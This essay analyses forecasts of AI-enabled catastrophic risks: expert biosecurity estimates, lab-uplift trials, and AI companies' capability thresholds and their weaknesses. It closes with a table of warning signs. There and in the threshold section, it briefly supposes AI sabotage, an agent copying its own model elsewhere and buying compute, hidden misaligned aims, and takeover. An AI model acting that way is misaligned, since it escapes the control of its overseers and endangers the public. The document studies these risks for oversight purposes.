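The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, is the best-documented attempt to estimate how AI would change a threat. It summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that chance.

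One of those capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. Another was enabling half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. For the influenza scenario, the experts also estimated the effect of safeguards under which AI companies would keep their models' parameters private and prevent users from getting round the safety filters, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

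| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Over three years, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 0.9%, and 1.5% adds up to about 4.4%.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If we took the experts' answers literally, by the time the study was published their estimate should already have been five times their baseline.

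There is good reason not to take the experts' forecasts too literally. Those who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s were probably imagining a system that could do many other things too. When o3 passed it in 2025 without those other abilities, the result was less alarming than what they had imagined. The early pass may also mean that the test is a poorer guide to danger than they thought. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) stresses that information alone does no harm until somebody physically makes and releases a pathogen. Its view that public models added no meaningful risk predates o3, but the need for these physical steps doesn't depend on how good the models are.

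Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 trial with novices before those results were available. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

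Specialists expected AI to do well on the written test much later than it did, and to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did. A good test result therefore doesn't show that AI can do the task people care about. An estimate should use the measurement closest to the actual harm, which here is the trial, even though its models are now old.

After seeing the results, the participants lowered their median estimate of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. These estimates aren't strictly comparable with those in the earlier survey, because they also count outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Opinions varied widely in the first round, when a quarter of the participants gave at most 0.005% and another quarter gave at least 1%, which is 200 times as high. The range narrowed after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, although closer agreement doesn't guarantee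 that they are right.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies face the same problem whenever they release a model. Their safety frameworks mostly rely on testing rather than calculated probabilities. A company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests each new model for them, and adds safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. Of the four factors, the tests measure capability, while the safeguards restrict access and strengthen defences.

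Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains four thresholds, two of which, CB-1 and CB-2, are for chemical and biological weapons. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-class experts.

Another threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A moderately capable system reaches it if people rely on it heavily and give it enough access that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Including this threshold makes sense because a company can create that risk just by giving an existing model more access.

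The fourth is the threshold for automated AI research, which includes "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the decision rests on what the company expects from future models. In a safety document dated the day before, the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the first depends on future models and the second describes a released one. By the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished, so a threshold based on expectations gives more warning.

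OpenAI has two main capability levels, High and Critical. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* explained in 2025 that, for biology, High means a model can substantially help novices make or obtain dangerous weapons, and Critical means it can help experts develop new ones. OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards to GPT-6 Astra because it was rated Critical for hacking.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 edition of its framework covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The company also sets an alert at a lower level of ability so that staff can prepare a response before a model reaches the threshold.

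Thresholds are easier to apply than probabilities, since a company can test whether a model finds software flaws but can't test whether an attack has a 1% chance of happening. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a model came to the threshold. A model just below it may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, particularly if millions of people can use it.

### Where thresholds fail

Tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying only on that judgement. By July, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had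 passed a threshold, which limits how much protection the thresholds give outsiders.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also judge themselves, and all three lose money if a rating delays a product. Outside reviewers help. METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company did. But a reviewer can check only what the company shows it. Zinner notes that the redactions in METR's assessment include forecasts for future models, which one would need to check a decision based on expectations. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

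OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would address part of this with thresholds shared by all companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing them mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely fragments. Before passing the first threshold, a developer would have to show above all that people could still monitor the model.

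A single scale such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would make it harder for a company to choose whichever test makes its models look best. However, InfoCom (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. Predicting text well is only distantly related to any particular harm, so perplexity would be a poor guide to which threats a model makes worse.

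The commitments can change too. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, had been part of its policy since the first version in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

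The argument about competitors is serious, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. But competitors existed in 2023 too. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the change among AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, so a revision can also accompany demanding new precautions.

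Even small revisions make results harder to compare. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. On 26 May, it changed its definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to track the threat better. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to get that result, but when a model is reported to be "below the threshold", it helps to check when that threshold was defined.

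A company's rating is therefore useful evidence about capability but weaker evidence about everything else. A rating that costs the company money, such as OpenAI's for Astra, deserves more trust than a reassuring one.

### Signs that should change the estimate

A useful sign is one that people would be much more likely to see if the threat were growing than if it weren't. Someone who gives a threat a 1% chance, then sees a sign that is four times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't, should raise their estimate to about 4%. They should lower their estimate if they expected to see the sign and it never appears.

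It helps to decide in advance what each result would mean, because people can explain away almost anything afterwards. Parry and colleagues did this for biological risk by asking forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, the median estimated probability of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030, so a result well above that would be a clear reason to worry.

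The signs below are suggestions of the same kind for the main threats.

| Threat | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | losses that grow much faster than the tenth or so recorded in 2025 | banks stop most transfers to scammers before the money moves |
| Cyberattack | a model takes over a well-defended network, or an open-weight model completes "The Last Ones" | software updates reach most users within days |
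| Biological weapons | novices with current AI do several times as well as those without it | a large new trial finds no gain, or DNA sellers must screen all orders |
| Mass persuasion | repeated conversations with AI change people's votes months later | the effects of repeated conversations fade as fast as those of single ones |
| Surveillance | a government identifies anonymous critics by the thousand | agents rarely identify people who are actively hiding |
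| Loss of control before AGI | an agent copies its model elsewhere and pays for the computers | agents stay within their limits as their tasks get longer and harder |
| Seizure of power | one person can command armed machines without human operators | outside auditors can confirm that military AI refuses illegal orders |
| Gradual loss of influence | officials almost never overrule AI recommendations | people keep overruling them, and their decisions stand |
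| Loss of nuclear deterrence | somebody demonstrates a way to track submarines across an ocean | better sensors repeatedly fail to find submarines in tests |
| AI takeover | researchers find a misaligned aim that lasts for months, or AI runs whole supply chains | auditors reliably find aims that others have planted, and find none in real models |

For the AGI-level threats, evidence about when the capability will arrive also matters. But a change in that forecast should change only the estimate of the first factor, unless there is a separate reason to think that access, intent or defences have changed.

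Some signs will be hard to see. An intelligence agency won't announce that it can read everyone's messages, and a company may not notice a hidden aim in its own model. A quiet year also isn't very reassuring when the threat is a rare catastrophe. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the annual chance is 0.1%, that figure is 99%, so ten years without an attack are only weak evidence that the risk is the lower one.
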